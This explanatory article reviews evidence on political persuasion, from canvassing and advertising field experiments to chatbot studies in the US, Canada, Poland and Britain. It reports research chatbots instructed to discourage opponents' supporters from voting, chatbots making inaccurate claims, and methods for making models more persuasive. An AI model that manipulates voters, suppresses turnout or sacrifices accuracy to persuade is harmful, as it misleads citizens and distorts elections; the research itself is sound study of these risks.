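# Can AI Persuasion Change How People Vote, and Which Voters Are Most Susceptible?

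## What counts as changing a vote, and how much did campaigns change before AI?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. In politics, the tool is usually a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write messages and hold conversations. A chatbot is an LLM that people talk to. A campaign, government or AI company could use an LLM to write leaflets and advertisements, or to argue with voters one at a time. Researchers have run many experiments to measure how much such arguments persuade people.

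Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that nearly all the evidence on chatbots comes from survey experiments, which are randomised studies in which people, usually for pay, see a message or hold a conversation and then answer questions. A field experiment is also randomised, but it takes place where people would ordinarily meet the message, such as at the front door, on television or in a Facebook feed. The difference matters because political scientists had spent decades testing ordinary campaigns in both ways before chatbots arrived, and the field results were mostly disappointing.

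### From an attitude to a ballot

A person's attitude towards a candidate here means how favourably they rate her, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. That attitude influences their vote intention, which is whom they say they would vote for. They then have to turn out, and the vote they cast may not match what they told the survey. A change at one of these stages may not lead to a change at the next. Someone can warm to a candidate and still prefer her opponent, or switch sides in October and stay at home in November. Campaigns also work on turnout directly through mobilisation, which means getting people who already agree to act or turn out, as distinct from changing their minds.

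Most experiments cover the first two links, because a questionnaire is enough to measure them. Turnout is harder to measure, but in the United States voter files record whether each registered person voted. Because the vote itself is secret, researchers who want to measure real votes have to send a message to some precincts (the small areas for which officials report results), withhold it from others, and compare the vote totals. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) did this with digital advertisements that received more than 1.1 million views, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. Such studies are rare, so when a paper reports an effect on "vote choice", the outcome is usually what people said about their vote.

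### A thousand invented voters

In an invented race between two candidates, Rivera and Novak, a researcher randomly assigns 500 voters to read a message praising Rivera and 500 others, the control group, to read a text about recycling. Because the assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance in age, party and every other trait, measured or not. Afterwards everyone rates Rivera from 0 to 100. Her average is 53 among those who read the message and 50 in the control group. The 3-point difference is the treatment effect. Comparing voters' ratings before and after the message, without a control group, would be less reliable because that week's news could also change the ratings.

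Everyone then says whom they would vote for. In the control group, 200 of the 500 people (40%) choose Rivera, compared with 215 (43%) of the message readers. The difference is 3 percentage points (pp), or 15 extra supporters. This is not a 3% increase, since 215 is 7.5% more than 200. If all 15 would otherwise have voted for Novak, the gap between the candidates changes by 30 votes, because each switch takes a vote from Novak and gives one to Rivera. If they would otherwise have stayed at home, the gap changes by 15. Some papers report the effect on a candidate's share and others the effect on the margin, and the same result can look twice as large when reported as a change in margin.

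To compare results across different scales, researchers convert them into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. If ratings of Rivera have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 3-point effect is 0.1 SD. For a yes-or-no vote, the standard deviation is the square root of p × (1 − p), where p is the share voting for the candidate (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024, *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*). In an evenly split race that is 0.5, so a shift of 1 pp is 0.02 SD. Converting an effect on an attitude scale into percentage points this way gives only a rough estimate. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive chatbot conversation moved attitudes toward a policy by 0.36 SD, which converts to 18 pp, but yes-or-no support for it moved by 21 pp.

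The number of votes changed by a 3-point rise in Rivera's average rating depends on where voters started. Suppose each voter picks Rivera if they rate her above 50, and the message lifts all 500 readers by exactly 3 points. If half began at 10 and half at 90, they end at 13 and 93, and no vote changes. If 100 of them began at 49, those 100 switch to Rivera, so the same average rise shifts the vote by 20 percentage points. The average would also rise by 3 points if 50 readers jumped 30 points each and the other 450 didn't move. Rivera would gain 50 votes if those 50 were opponents who went from 30 to 60, but none if they were supporters who went from 60 to 90.

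The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group reads. If that group reads a message praising Novak instead of the recycling text, and it works as well as the one for Rivera, Rivera's support in that group falls from 40% to 37%. With the other group at 43%, the study reports a difference of 6 pp, though each message moved its readers by only 3 pp. The design is sound, and a larger gap is easier to detect, but it measures how far apart two persuaders can push two groups rather than how much one campaign gains by adding a message. Readers of the AI experiments on candidate choice therefore have to check which comparison each one makes.

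A thousand people are also too few. With 500 in each group, luck alone would often produce a gap of 3 pp, and the 95% confidence interval around that gap (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about −3 to +9 pp. Detecting a true effect of 1 pp four times out of five would take nearly 80,000 people in a plain comparison of two equal groups. Researchers can reduce that number by adjusting for what people said beforehand, but single campaign studies are still often uninformative. The useful evidence comes from very large experiments or from pooling many smaller ones.

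### What canvassers, mail and telephone calls achieve

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments and near-experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, and television and online advertising in American campaigns, and added nine studies of their own. In the earlier studies, contact within two months of a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points (pp), with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that such contact persuades about 1 voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate consistent with the literature is about 1 in 175. Survey error does not explain the result, because the experiments that randomised precincts and used official vote counts found an average effect of −0.02 pp.

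The older literature had little good evidence, though, on personal contact close to an election, where one would expect persuasion to work best. Eight earlier studies of such contact averaged −2 pp with a standard error of 1.7, too imprecise to show whether it had an effect. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, a canvassing organisation, during two elections in 2015 and the general election of 2016. The organisation first recruited voters by mail into online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that people would be less likely to connect the surveys with a later visit. Canvassers then knocked, confirmed who had answered, and delivered either a political message or an unrelated one. The comparison included only people who came to the door. For the political message, canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then talked about the candidates' records on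 it.

Personal contact is the closest thing in the pre-AI literature to a chatbot conversation, and it had no detectable effect near election day. The pooled experimental estimate from the last two months of the 2016 race was −0.005 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.020. Adding the organisation's later targeted canvassing and the older studies gives an estimate of 0.58 percentage points for personal contact, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

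Bad canvassing is not a plausible explanation, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 pp in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, and its mobilisation visits in North Carolina in 2016 raised turnout by nearly 2 pp. The type of election and the date were different. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that tracked an early effect as election day approached, and three of them also tested the same kind of contact again later. The table gives the effect on support for the candidate in percentage points.

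| Race and type of contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured late |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Governor of Texas, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| US Senate in Ohio, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | no test |

All of the figures in the first column, and none of the others, are statistically distinguishable from zero. Researchers who collected only the first column's data would conclude that the campaign worked.

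Results were different in elections without party labels. The average effect was 3.2 percentage points in ballot measures, where voters decide directly on a policy (interval 1.4 to 5.0), and 4.5 points in primaries, where members of one party compete for its nomination (interval −1.4 to 10.4). Kalla and Broockman describe both as clear effects, but the evidence for primaries is weaker because the interval includes zero.

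### Why a general election is harder

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is largely about party labels. A general-election ballot shows voters which candidate belongs to their party, and American voters' parties now closely match their views on most issues. A new fact about a candidate therefore tends to give voters one more reason to vote as they would have anyway. The voters a campaign could win over with a well-chosen fact are those whose views conflict with their party's, and there are fewer and fewer of them. In a primary, voters can't use the party label to choose between candidates because all the candidates share it.

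Rival messages also limit the effect of late campaigning. A message can give voters new information or draw their attention to something they already know. By late October, the news and both campaigns have supplied most of the information that voters care to retain, and each side's favourite topic competes with the other's. An advertisement in May faces far less competition, which would explain why early effects appear and then disappear.

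A door-to-door canvassing experiment in North Carolina illustrates the role of party labels. Canvassers left leaflets about the race for governor and an officially nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court. The leaflets raised support for the court candidate by 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly 9 percentage points. The estimated effect in the governor's race was 0.07 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

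This evidence counts against two older explanations. The first is that campaigns persuade voters but cancel each other out. In an experiment that randomises individuals, however, the opposing campaign doesn't know who is in the treatment group and can't target its reply at them, so an effect should still show. The second is that voters have already heard so much that one more contact adds nothing. But most people in the canvassing studies had received no other persuasive visit, and contact did have effects in hard-fought primaries and ballot measures.

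That leaves open why voters stick to their party. They may be so loyal that they ignore new information, or they may already know so much that one more fact changes little. The same two researchers tested this in the 2020 presidential race, when voters knew a great deal about Donald Trump and less about Joe Biden. If blind loyalty were the reason, messages about either man would have little effect. They wrote more than 400 messages, and those about Biden had much larger effects. Messages about Trump lowered his ratings on the particular subject they covered, so people had taken the information in, but their overall view of him hardly changed. Specific, factual messages also did much better than vague attacks like those real campaigns often use. This suggests that campaigns have larger effects when they tell voters something new about a candidate they have not yet made up their minds about.

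Some campaigns have changed votes even late in a general election, and these exceptions fit that account. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote to those who shared its position, correcting mistaken beliefs about where the sitting Republican senator stood. The letters moved the vote by 3.9 percentage points. Working America used its early experiments to find responsive voters and then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations compared with conventional targeting, according to Kalla and Broockman's plain-language summary, *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017). The estimates for this later targeting do not come from random assignment, and Kalla and Broockman warn that the exceptions could be flukes. The method is also expensive and needs survey answers that most voters never give.

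### Advertisements in surveys

In survey experiments on advertising, participants actually watch the advertisement, whereas real campaigns can't be sure that voters will. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, with 49 real advertisements and 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they drew a new national sample and showed people one or two current campaign advertisements or, as a control, a car insurance advertisement. Participants then rated the candidate on a scale from 1 to 5 and said how they intended to vote.

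The advertisements moved ratings by 0.049 points in the intended direction, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The sample was large enough to distinguish this effect from zero. Vote intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, but the standard error was the same size, so that effect can't be distinguished from zero. The invented example showed the same gap between attitude and vote. The researchers expected this gap in their results because they consider ratings easier to change than vote intention.

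No type of advertisement worked far better than the small averages. Attacks did about as well as positive messages, and it made little difference whether a campaign or an outside group had paid. Advertisements in the general election moved ratings by 0.123 points more than those in the primaries, whereas field evidence usually shows larger effects in primaries. The 0.123 figure comes from *Errata*, a later note that corrects eight numbers in the paper and changes none of its conclusions. The difference is not statistically significant and concerns ratings taken minutes after viewing, so it doesn't support the field pattern, but is only weak evidence against it.

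The weekly results also show how easily chance can mislead. The largest positive estimate in any week was 0.432 points, almost nine times the average. If researchers had published only the statistically significant weeks, readers would have seen a few large effects, some in the wrong direction, and theorists would probably have proposed explanations for each.

Hewitt and colleagues avoided selective publication by obtaining the complete archive of experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had run through one testing company, Swayable, in 2018 and 2020. The archive covered 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement moved vote choice, measured immediately, by 2.3 pp in races below the presidency in 2018, 1.2 pp in those races in 2020, and 0.8 pp in the 2020 presidential race. The presidential figure is close to what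 Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found four years earlier, and the larger effects in lesser-known races would be expected if advertisements persuade by informing voters. Hewitt and colleagues expect the effects to be much smaller when the advertisements run in the field.

### Two large field tests in 2020

Most field experiments test one letter or one visit, which makes them a weak test of a whole campaign. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, tested something closer to a full campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertising against Trump and for Biden in five battleground states, and withheld the advertisements from a random group of voters. The study covered 2 million people who paid limited attention to politics and whom Acronym considered persuadable. Those in the treatment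 group received an average of 754 advertisement views each.

Average turnout did not change detectably (−0.06 percentage points, standard error 0.12). It rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among people leaning towards Trump, a difference that is barely statistically significant. The experiment used voter files, which record who voted but not for whom, so it cannot show whether eight months of advertising changed anyone's choice of candidate.

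For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to remove all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. For another group of Facebook users, they removed only the political advertisements that advertisers had targeted using their own lists and other data. The study included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users in the control group saw about 23 political advertisements a week. Removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, ratings of the candidates, turnout or reported vote.

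The purpose of those advertisements partly explains this. Of the presidential advertisements that the Facebook control group saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade, and most went to people who already supported the party that had paid for them. The experiment is therefore a good test of what social media campaigning did in 2020, but less so of what a determined effort to change minds on the same platforms could have done.

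### Small effects and close races

The usual reply is that even small effects could decide a very close election. Coppock said this about his own results in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Yale's announcement of the 2016 study. Kalla and Broockman also accept a version of this argument. Most field experiments test one additional contact, and many effects too small to detect might add up over a whole campaign.

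If a campaign contacted all 4 million voters in a state and persuaded 1 in 800 to switch from its opponent, it would gain 5,000 votes and the opponent would lose 5,000. The margin would move by 10,000 votes, or a quarter of a percentage point. That would overturn only an extremely close result, and only if the opponent did not do the same. With the 0.8 percentage point effect that Hewitt and colleagues measured immediately after people viewed an advertisement, the margin would move by 64,000 votes, but the survey effect is unlikely to hold at that scale. Their simulations support a more modest claim. Advertisements commonly do 50% better or worse than average, so a campaign that tests its advertisements and shows a good one to millions of people could win a close race that it would have lost with a poor one.

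In *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, Nickerson and Rogers (2020) think even the experimental figures are probably too high, because experiments isolate one element from the noise of a real campaign or take place when voters' party loyalties are not fully active. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertising in 2016 could not plausibly have shifted turnout enough to change the result, given how little effect the $8.9 million campaign in their own study had.

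Campaigns judge advertising by the cost of each vote, so an effect too small to detect among tens of thousands of users could still be worth the money. Allcott and colleagues estimate that $1,000 of presidential advertising on Facebook produced about 14 net votes, counting a switch from one candidate to the other as two. The interval runs from −1 to 30, so the true figure may well be zero. The interval also includes the six votes per $1,000 that an earlier study estimated for television.

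## Can a conversation with an AI change whom people say they will vote for?

Canvassers who talked with voters at the door late in the 2016 campaign had no detectable effect on whom those voters supported. A chatbot also tries to persuade through conversation, but it can discuss whatever issue a voter raises and costs far less than a canvasser. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. In each country, they randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

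The chatbots changed what people said about their vote in all three countries. The gap between people who had talked to opposing chatbots was 2 to 3 percentage points in the United States and roughly three times as large in Canada and Poland.

### Eight minutes with a partisan chatbot

The team recruited 2,306 people (1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents) for the American experiment through Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, two companies that supply paid survey participants. The experiment ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024, about two months before the election, according to the peer review file that *Nature* published for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025).

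Participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also rated their chance of voting from 0 to 100 and said what they would do if the election took place that day; the options included a third candidate and not voting. Half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19, while the other half picked a personal quality, such as integrity or competence, from another list of 19. Everyone wrote a few sentences about why that issue or quality mattered and how the candidates compared on it.

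The chatbot received all these answers. Its instructions were to explain why its candidate was better, to stay respectful and fact-based, and to begin by acknowledging the person's views. It also had to encourage people to vote if they already favoured its candidate and discourage them from voting if they didn't, for example by arguing that one vote makes no difference or that abstaining is a form of protest. Three AI agents produced each reply. One decided whether a web search was needed, one ran the search, and one wrote the message. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. Participants wrote about 32 words in the first round and slightly fewer in each later one.

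The researchers had told participants that the study examined how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. They explained only in the debriefing that it had been instructed to persuade. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew about the persuasion in advance, which doesn't match the procedure Lin and colleagues describe for the American experiment. Many participants presumably worked it out, since the chatbot argued openly for one side.

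Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions again. After adjustment for their first answers, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump on the 100-point scale than people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). Stated support for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after the pro-Harris chatbot than after the pro-Trump one, and stated support for Trump was 2.2 percentage points higher after the pro-Trump chatbot than after the pro-Harris one.

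### What one chatbot achieves

These figures are the gap between people who talked to rival chatbots, like the rival messages for Rivera and Novak. The average effect of one chatbot is therefore half the gap, or about 1.4 points in preference and 1.3 percentage points in stated votes. The experiment had no third group that talked about something neutral, so it can't show whether one chatbot had a larger effect than the other.

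Lin and colleagues also compared each group's answers before and after the conversation. Stated support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among the 1,174 people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, a net gain of about 25 people. Stated support for Trump rose by 1.4 points among the 1,132 who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot, a net gain of about 16.

Before-and-after changes are weaker evidence than differences between randomised groups. Eight minutes is too short for news events to affect the answers, but people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time. In Canada, Mark Carney's supporters who had put their chance of voting at 100, the maximum, gave answers 1.2 points lower on average after talking to the chatbot that urged them to vote for him. His less certain supporters went up by 5.4 points, and some of that rise may be because low answers also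 tend to be followed by higher ones. Compared with the rival chatbot, the pro-Carney chatbot made no detectable difference to how likely his supporters said they were to vote.

The American result looks more ordinary in the single-chatbot figures. An eight-minute conversation with a chatbot had a somewhat larger effect than one presidential advertisement, which in the earlier surveys moved ratings by about 1.2 points and stated votes by 0.7 to 0.8 pp. The comparison is rough because people rated one candidate at a time in the advertising study that measured ratings, but placed themselves between two candidates in the chatbot study.

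*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) that *Nature* published alongside Lin and colleagues' *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, makes the difference between chatbots and advertising sound larger. Vargiu and Nai write that a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points, and compare this with the smaller average effect of advertising. But 2.9 points is the difference in support between people who talked to opposing chatbots, while the advertising studies compared people who saw an advertisement with people who saw no political message. Lin and colleagues were more careful, telling reviewers that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the American race.

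### Larger effects in Canada and Poland

The Canadian experiment covered the contest between Carney, the Liberal leader, and Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. Canadians vote for a local member of parliament, so the experiment measured vote choice by which party people said they would pick in their own district. The Polish experiment covered the contest between Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw, and Karol Nawrocki, the more right-wing candidate.

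In Canada and Poland, everyone discussed a policy issue, and the chatbots no longer tried to talk the other side's supporters out of voting. The researchers also randomised the underlying LLM, using versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Llama in Canada and of GPT and DeepSeek in Poland, and found no significant difference in how well they persuaded. Some participants talked to altered chatbots, such as one that had to avoid facts and, in Poland, one that had to avoid tailoring its arguments to the person. The table therefore covers only the 766 of 1,530 Canadian participants and 523 of 2,118 Polish participants who talked to the standard version. Each figure is the gap between the results for the two opposing chatbots, with its 95% confidence interval.

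| Election | Preference between the two candidates (points out of 100) | Stated vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski (pp) | Stated vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4) | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |
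| Poland, run-off | same question | 11.4 (6.5 to 16.2) | 13.3 (8.1 to 18.4) |

Halving the figures in the first column gives an effect of about 5 points for a single chatbot in both countries, which is consistent with the before-and-after changes. Preferences moved 4.6 points towards Carney and 5.2 towards Poilievre in Canada, and 5.2 points in each direction in Poland. Stated votes in Canada rose by 5.0 pp for Carney and 7.2 pp for Poilievre after conversations with the chatbots that favoured them. These effects are far larger than those of ordinary campaign contact late in a general election, but the campaign effects were measured in the field and these in a survey minutes after the conversation.

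The chatbots had less success with turnout. In the United States, people rated their chance of voting about 2 points out of 100 higher after talking to their own candidate's chatbot than after talking to the opponent's. The chatbots also tried to discourage the opponent's supporters from voting, but those supporters' stated chance of voting did not fall. In Canada, the chatbots had no detectable effect on either candidate's supporters, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to say they would vote.

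### Why Americans moved less

Lin and colleagues suggested three explanations in their replies to reviewers. First, Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. Second, they were choosing in a two-party contest, whereas Canada and Poland have several parties. Third, the American chatbots may have been less persuasive because they asked a candidate's opponents both to prefer that candidate and not to vote.

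The first explanation has the most support. It fits the earlier finding that messages about Biden moved voters more than messages about Trump. The American participants also started with firmer views. The statistical model, which relies mostly on people's first answers, accounted for 94% of the variation in their second answers, compared with about 79% in the other two countries. Most Americans who already favoured the chatbot's candidate started at or near the end of the scale, so they had almost no room to move further.

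The Polish run-off counts against the second explanation, at least in its simplest form. If the chatbots did better because voters had more candidates to choose from, the effect should have shrunk when the question offered only Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, but the estimates were larger. People in multi-party systems may still be less attached to any one party and so easier to persuade, which a question about the run-off can't test.

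Vargiu and Nai, who also reviewed the paper, had raised the problem of mixed messages. The experiments can't settle it, because the team dropped the instruction to discourage voting at the same time as it moved to other countries. The topic of conversation, which also changed, did make some difference. Half of the American conversations were about personal qualities, and in these the gap between the chatbots was about 1.9 points, compared with about 3.8 when the conversation was about policy. Even 3.8 points is well under half the effect in Canada or Poland, where every conversation was about policy.

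### A ballot measure and a chatbot about cats

In the week before the American election, the team ran a smaller experiment on Question 4 in Massachusetts, a proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. The 501 participants rated their position from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes). Unlike the three experiments on candidates, this one included a neutral chatbot. It tried to convince some participants that cats are better than dogs, so they also spent several minutes with a persuasive AI.

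The researchers divided people by their first answer. Among the 99 strong opponents, who started below 20, a chatbot arguing for a yes vote raised support by 14.8 points compared with the one about cats (interval 6.0 to 23.7). Among the 209 strong supporters, who started above 80, a chatbot arguing for a no vote lowered support by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). The 193 people in between talked to a chatbot arguing for one side or the other, with no neutral group. The two groups ended up 22.7 points apart (17.0 to 28.5), or about 11 points per chatbot.

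The opponents appear to have moved further than the supporters, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and Lin and colleagues removed a sentence speculating about it. The effects remained significant after the correction, and they are several times larger than those in the presidential race, even in the groups with a neutral comparison. Ordinary campaigns also have larger effects on ballot measures than on presidential races. But the outcome was a rating of support, so 11 points on this scale can't be read as 11 percentage points of the vote.

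### What the reviewers doubted

One reviewer questioned whether people on paid survey panels can stand in for voters in a campaign. Someone who agrees to spend several minutes with a chatbot, and expects to complete a task, may be more open to its arguments than a real voter, who is busier and more suspicious. Lin and colleagues largely conceded the point. They added to the paper that campaigns would struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot at all, especially the other side's voters, and that people who volunteer for studies of AI may respond more strongly than others.

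The study dealt better with narrower concerns about the sample. Of the Americans who completed the opening questions, 94% finished the study, and the drop-out rate did not differ detectably between the two chatbots. Leaving out the 65 people who failed an attention check changed the main result from 2.9 to 3.0 points. But these checks show only that the participants were attentive. The study got their attention by paying them, and a campaign would have to get voters' attention some other way.

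Reviewers also objected that the study measured no real behaviour. Lin and colleagues replied that they had debriefed participants before the election because they did not want to influence it. That is a good ethical reason, but it means the study can't show whether people who changed their stated preference also voted differently. The team contacted the American participants again more than a month later and found that about a third of the change in preference remained.

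A third group of objections concerned the scale. Vargiu and Nai pointed out that it forces people to weigh one candidate against the other, which might exaggerate the effect, and that a score of 50 could mean equal liking, equal dislike or indifference. Another reviewer noted that someone who moves from 100 to 98 will still vote the same way. Lin and colleagues answered both objections by pointing to the question about vote choice, which offered other options and showed a similar shift. This is a reasonable answer, though they had not planned the American analysis of vote choice in advance. They had planned the ones for Canada and the first round in Poland, where the effects were larger. When a reviewer objected that the paper tested too many things, they added a correction for multiple tests, and their main results held.

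Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, as people in experiments sometimes do, and those answers were easy to guess here. Comparing two chatbots doesn't remove this problem, because participants trying to please the researchers would move towards Harris in one group and towards Trump in the other. Comparing with a neutral chatbot doesn't remove it either, because the people who talked about cats had no reason to change their answers about drugs.

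Some of the results are hard to explain by politeness alone. The American chatbots also asked opponents not to vote, and opponents did not comply, although people may be reluctant to tell a survey that they'll stay at home. Chatbots that had to avoid facts argued just as openly for their candidate but persuaded people much less. In Massachusetts, views on legalising psychedelics moved along with support for Question 4, while views on cannabis did not change detectably. Participants eager to please would also have had as much reason to oblige in the United States as in Canada. None of these results measures how many people were just being agreeable, so politeness could still explain part of the 10-point gaps in Canada and Poland.

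### Accuracy on the left and right

The team checked the chatbots' claims with another AI system, from Perplexity, which searched the web and scored each message from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). In the American experiment, pro-Trump messages scored an average of 22.5 points lower than pro-Harris messages, though both chatbots had the same instruction to be fact-based. Using a statistical model, the team estimated that the gap shrank from about 35 points in the first message to about 9 in the last, mainly because the pro-Trump chatbot became more accurate.

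Both chatbots made mistakes. The pro-Harris chatbot told a participant that Harris supported Medicare for All, a universal public health insurance plan she had already abandoned. The pro-Trump chatbot credited Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs with substantial economic growth, and the checker marked it down for omitting that much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years.

The second example shows a weakness of the method. A fact-checker can test whether the economy grew, but how much credit Trump deserves is partly a matter of opinion. One reviewer raised this problem, and it appears in some of the published scores. The checker gave 0 to both a passage praising Harris's transparency and one praising Trump's integrity, largely because it rated them as biased. A low score can therefore mean that a message was false or one-sided.

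Lin and colleagues tested the method on 207 online articles that professional fact-checkers had already rated. A Perplexity model agreed with individual fact-checkers slightly more than the fact-checkers agreed with one another (average correlations of 0.69 and 0.62). They also showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, with the AI's verdicts, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. For every statement, the average response leaned towards agreeing with the verdict. This second test is weaker because people saw the verdict before giving their own opinion.

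The American gap does not seem to be specific to one LLM. When the researchers gave the opening texts of 400 participants to 12 other models, the arguments for Trump again scored lower. But the size of the gap differed in other countries. Vargiu and Nai write that chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates were "substantially more inaccurate" across countries, yet with the standard chatbots the gap was about 6 points in Poland and only 1 to 3 in Canada, depending on the model. In Massachusetts, where the two sides were for and against psychedelics, there was no detectable gap. Vargiu and Nai suspect the gap comes from an imbalance in what the models "know", but the experiments did not test the cause.

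Inaccuracy did not seem to help the chatbots persuade. The pro-Trump chatbot was no more effective than the pro-Harris one, and Lin and colleagues found no association between a conversation's accuracy and how much it persuaded people. They did not randomise accuracy, though, so a chatbot designed to lie might be more or less persuasive than these were.

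## What makes AI persuasive, and does it persuade better than people do?

The simplest form of AI persuasion is a written message that people read and can't reply to. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested such messages in late 2022 with the early models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In three survey experiments with 4,829 Americans, people read either an AI-written argument for a policy, such as a ban on assault weapons, or a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing. The AI-written arguments raised support for the policies by 1.8 to 3.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Arguments written by ordinary people raised support about as much, by 2.4 and 3.4 points in the two experiments that included them.

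Newer models seem to write more persuasive messages. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved views on policies by 9.7 points on average. But every group in the experiment read AI-written messages, so the figure is presumably the change from before to after reading rather than a difference from a control group.

A conversation with an AI persuades more than a message written by one. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by a further 3.6. Some of the difference may come from longer exposure, because the average conversation lasted nine minutes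 and a 200-word message takes about one minute to read.

### Model size, training and instructions

That comparison was a small part of a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points (pp), which here means points on the rating scale, not shares of people or votes.

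The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain in persuasiveness of 1.6 percentage points (interval 1.1 to 2.1). The pattern was clear among open models, which anyone can download and modify, and which the team had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points and could be zero (interval −1.2 to 1.9).

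Later training can matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, have the same estimated size, but the newer one was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive. The team estimates that a model trained with 100 times as much computation as the leading models would be only 3.2 points more persuasive than they are. OpenAI keeps its training details private, so the team can't tell which change made the newer GPT-4o more persuasive.

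Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Teaching open models to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing (0.3 pp, not statistically significant). They got better results by training a separate model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then having the system send the most promising of several possible replies. This added 2.3 pp to the open models' usual effect of 7.3 pp. It raised the effect of one small Llama model from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 pp, perhaps because their possible replies were similar, so choosing among them made less difference.

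Instructions made a similar difference. A chatbot told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about people's experiences and listening to the answers). Giving the chatbot information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

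### More claims and more errors

To find out why some chatbots persuaded more than others, the team counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. An AI model with web search scored 466,769 of these claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. Its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). The team counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did.

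The changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually led them to make more claims, and a larger share of those claims were wrong. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The persuasion training that worked on open models reduced their accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points.

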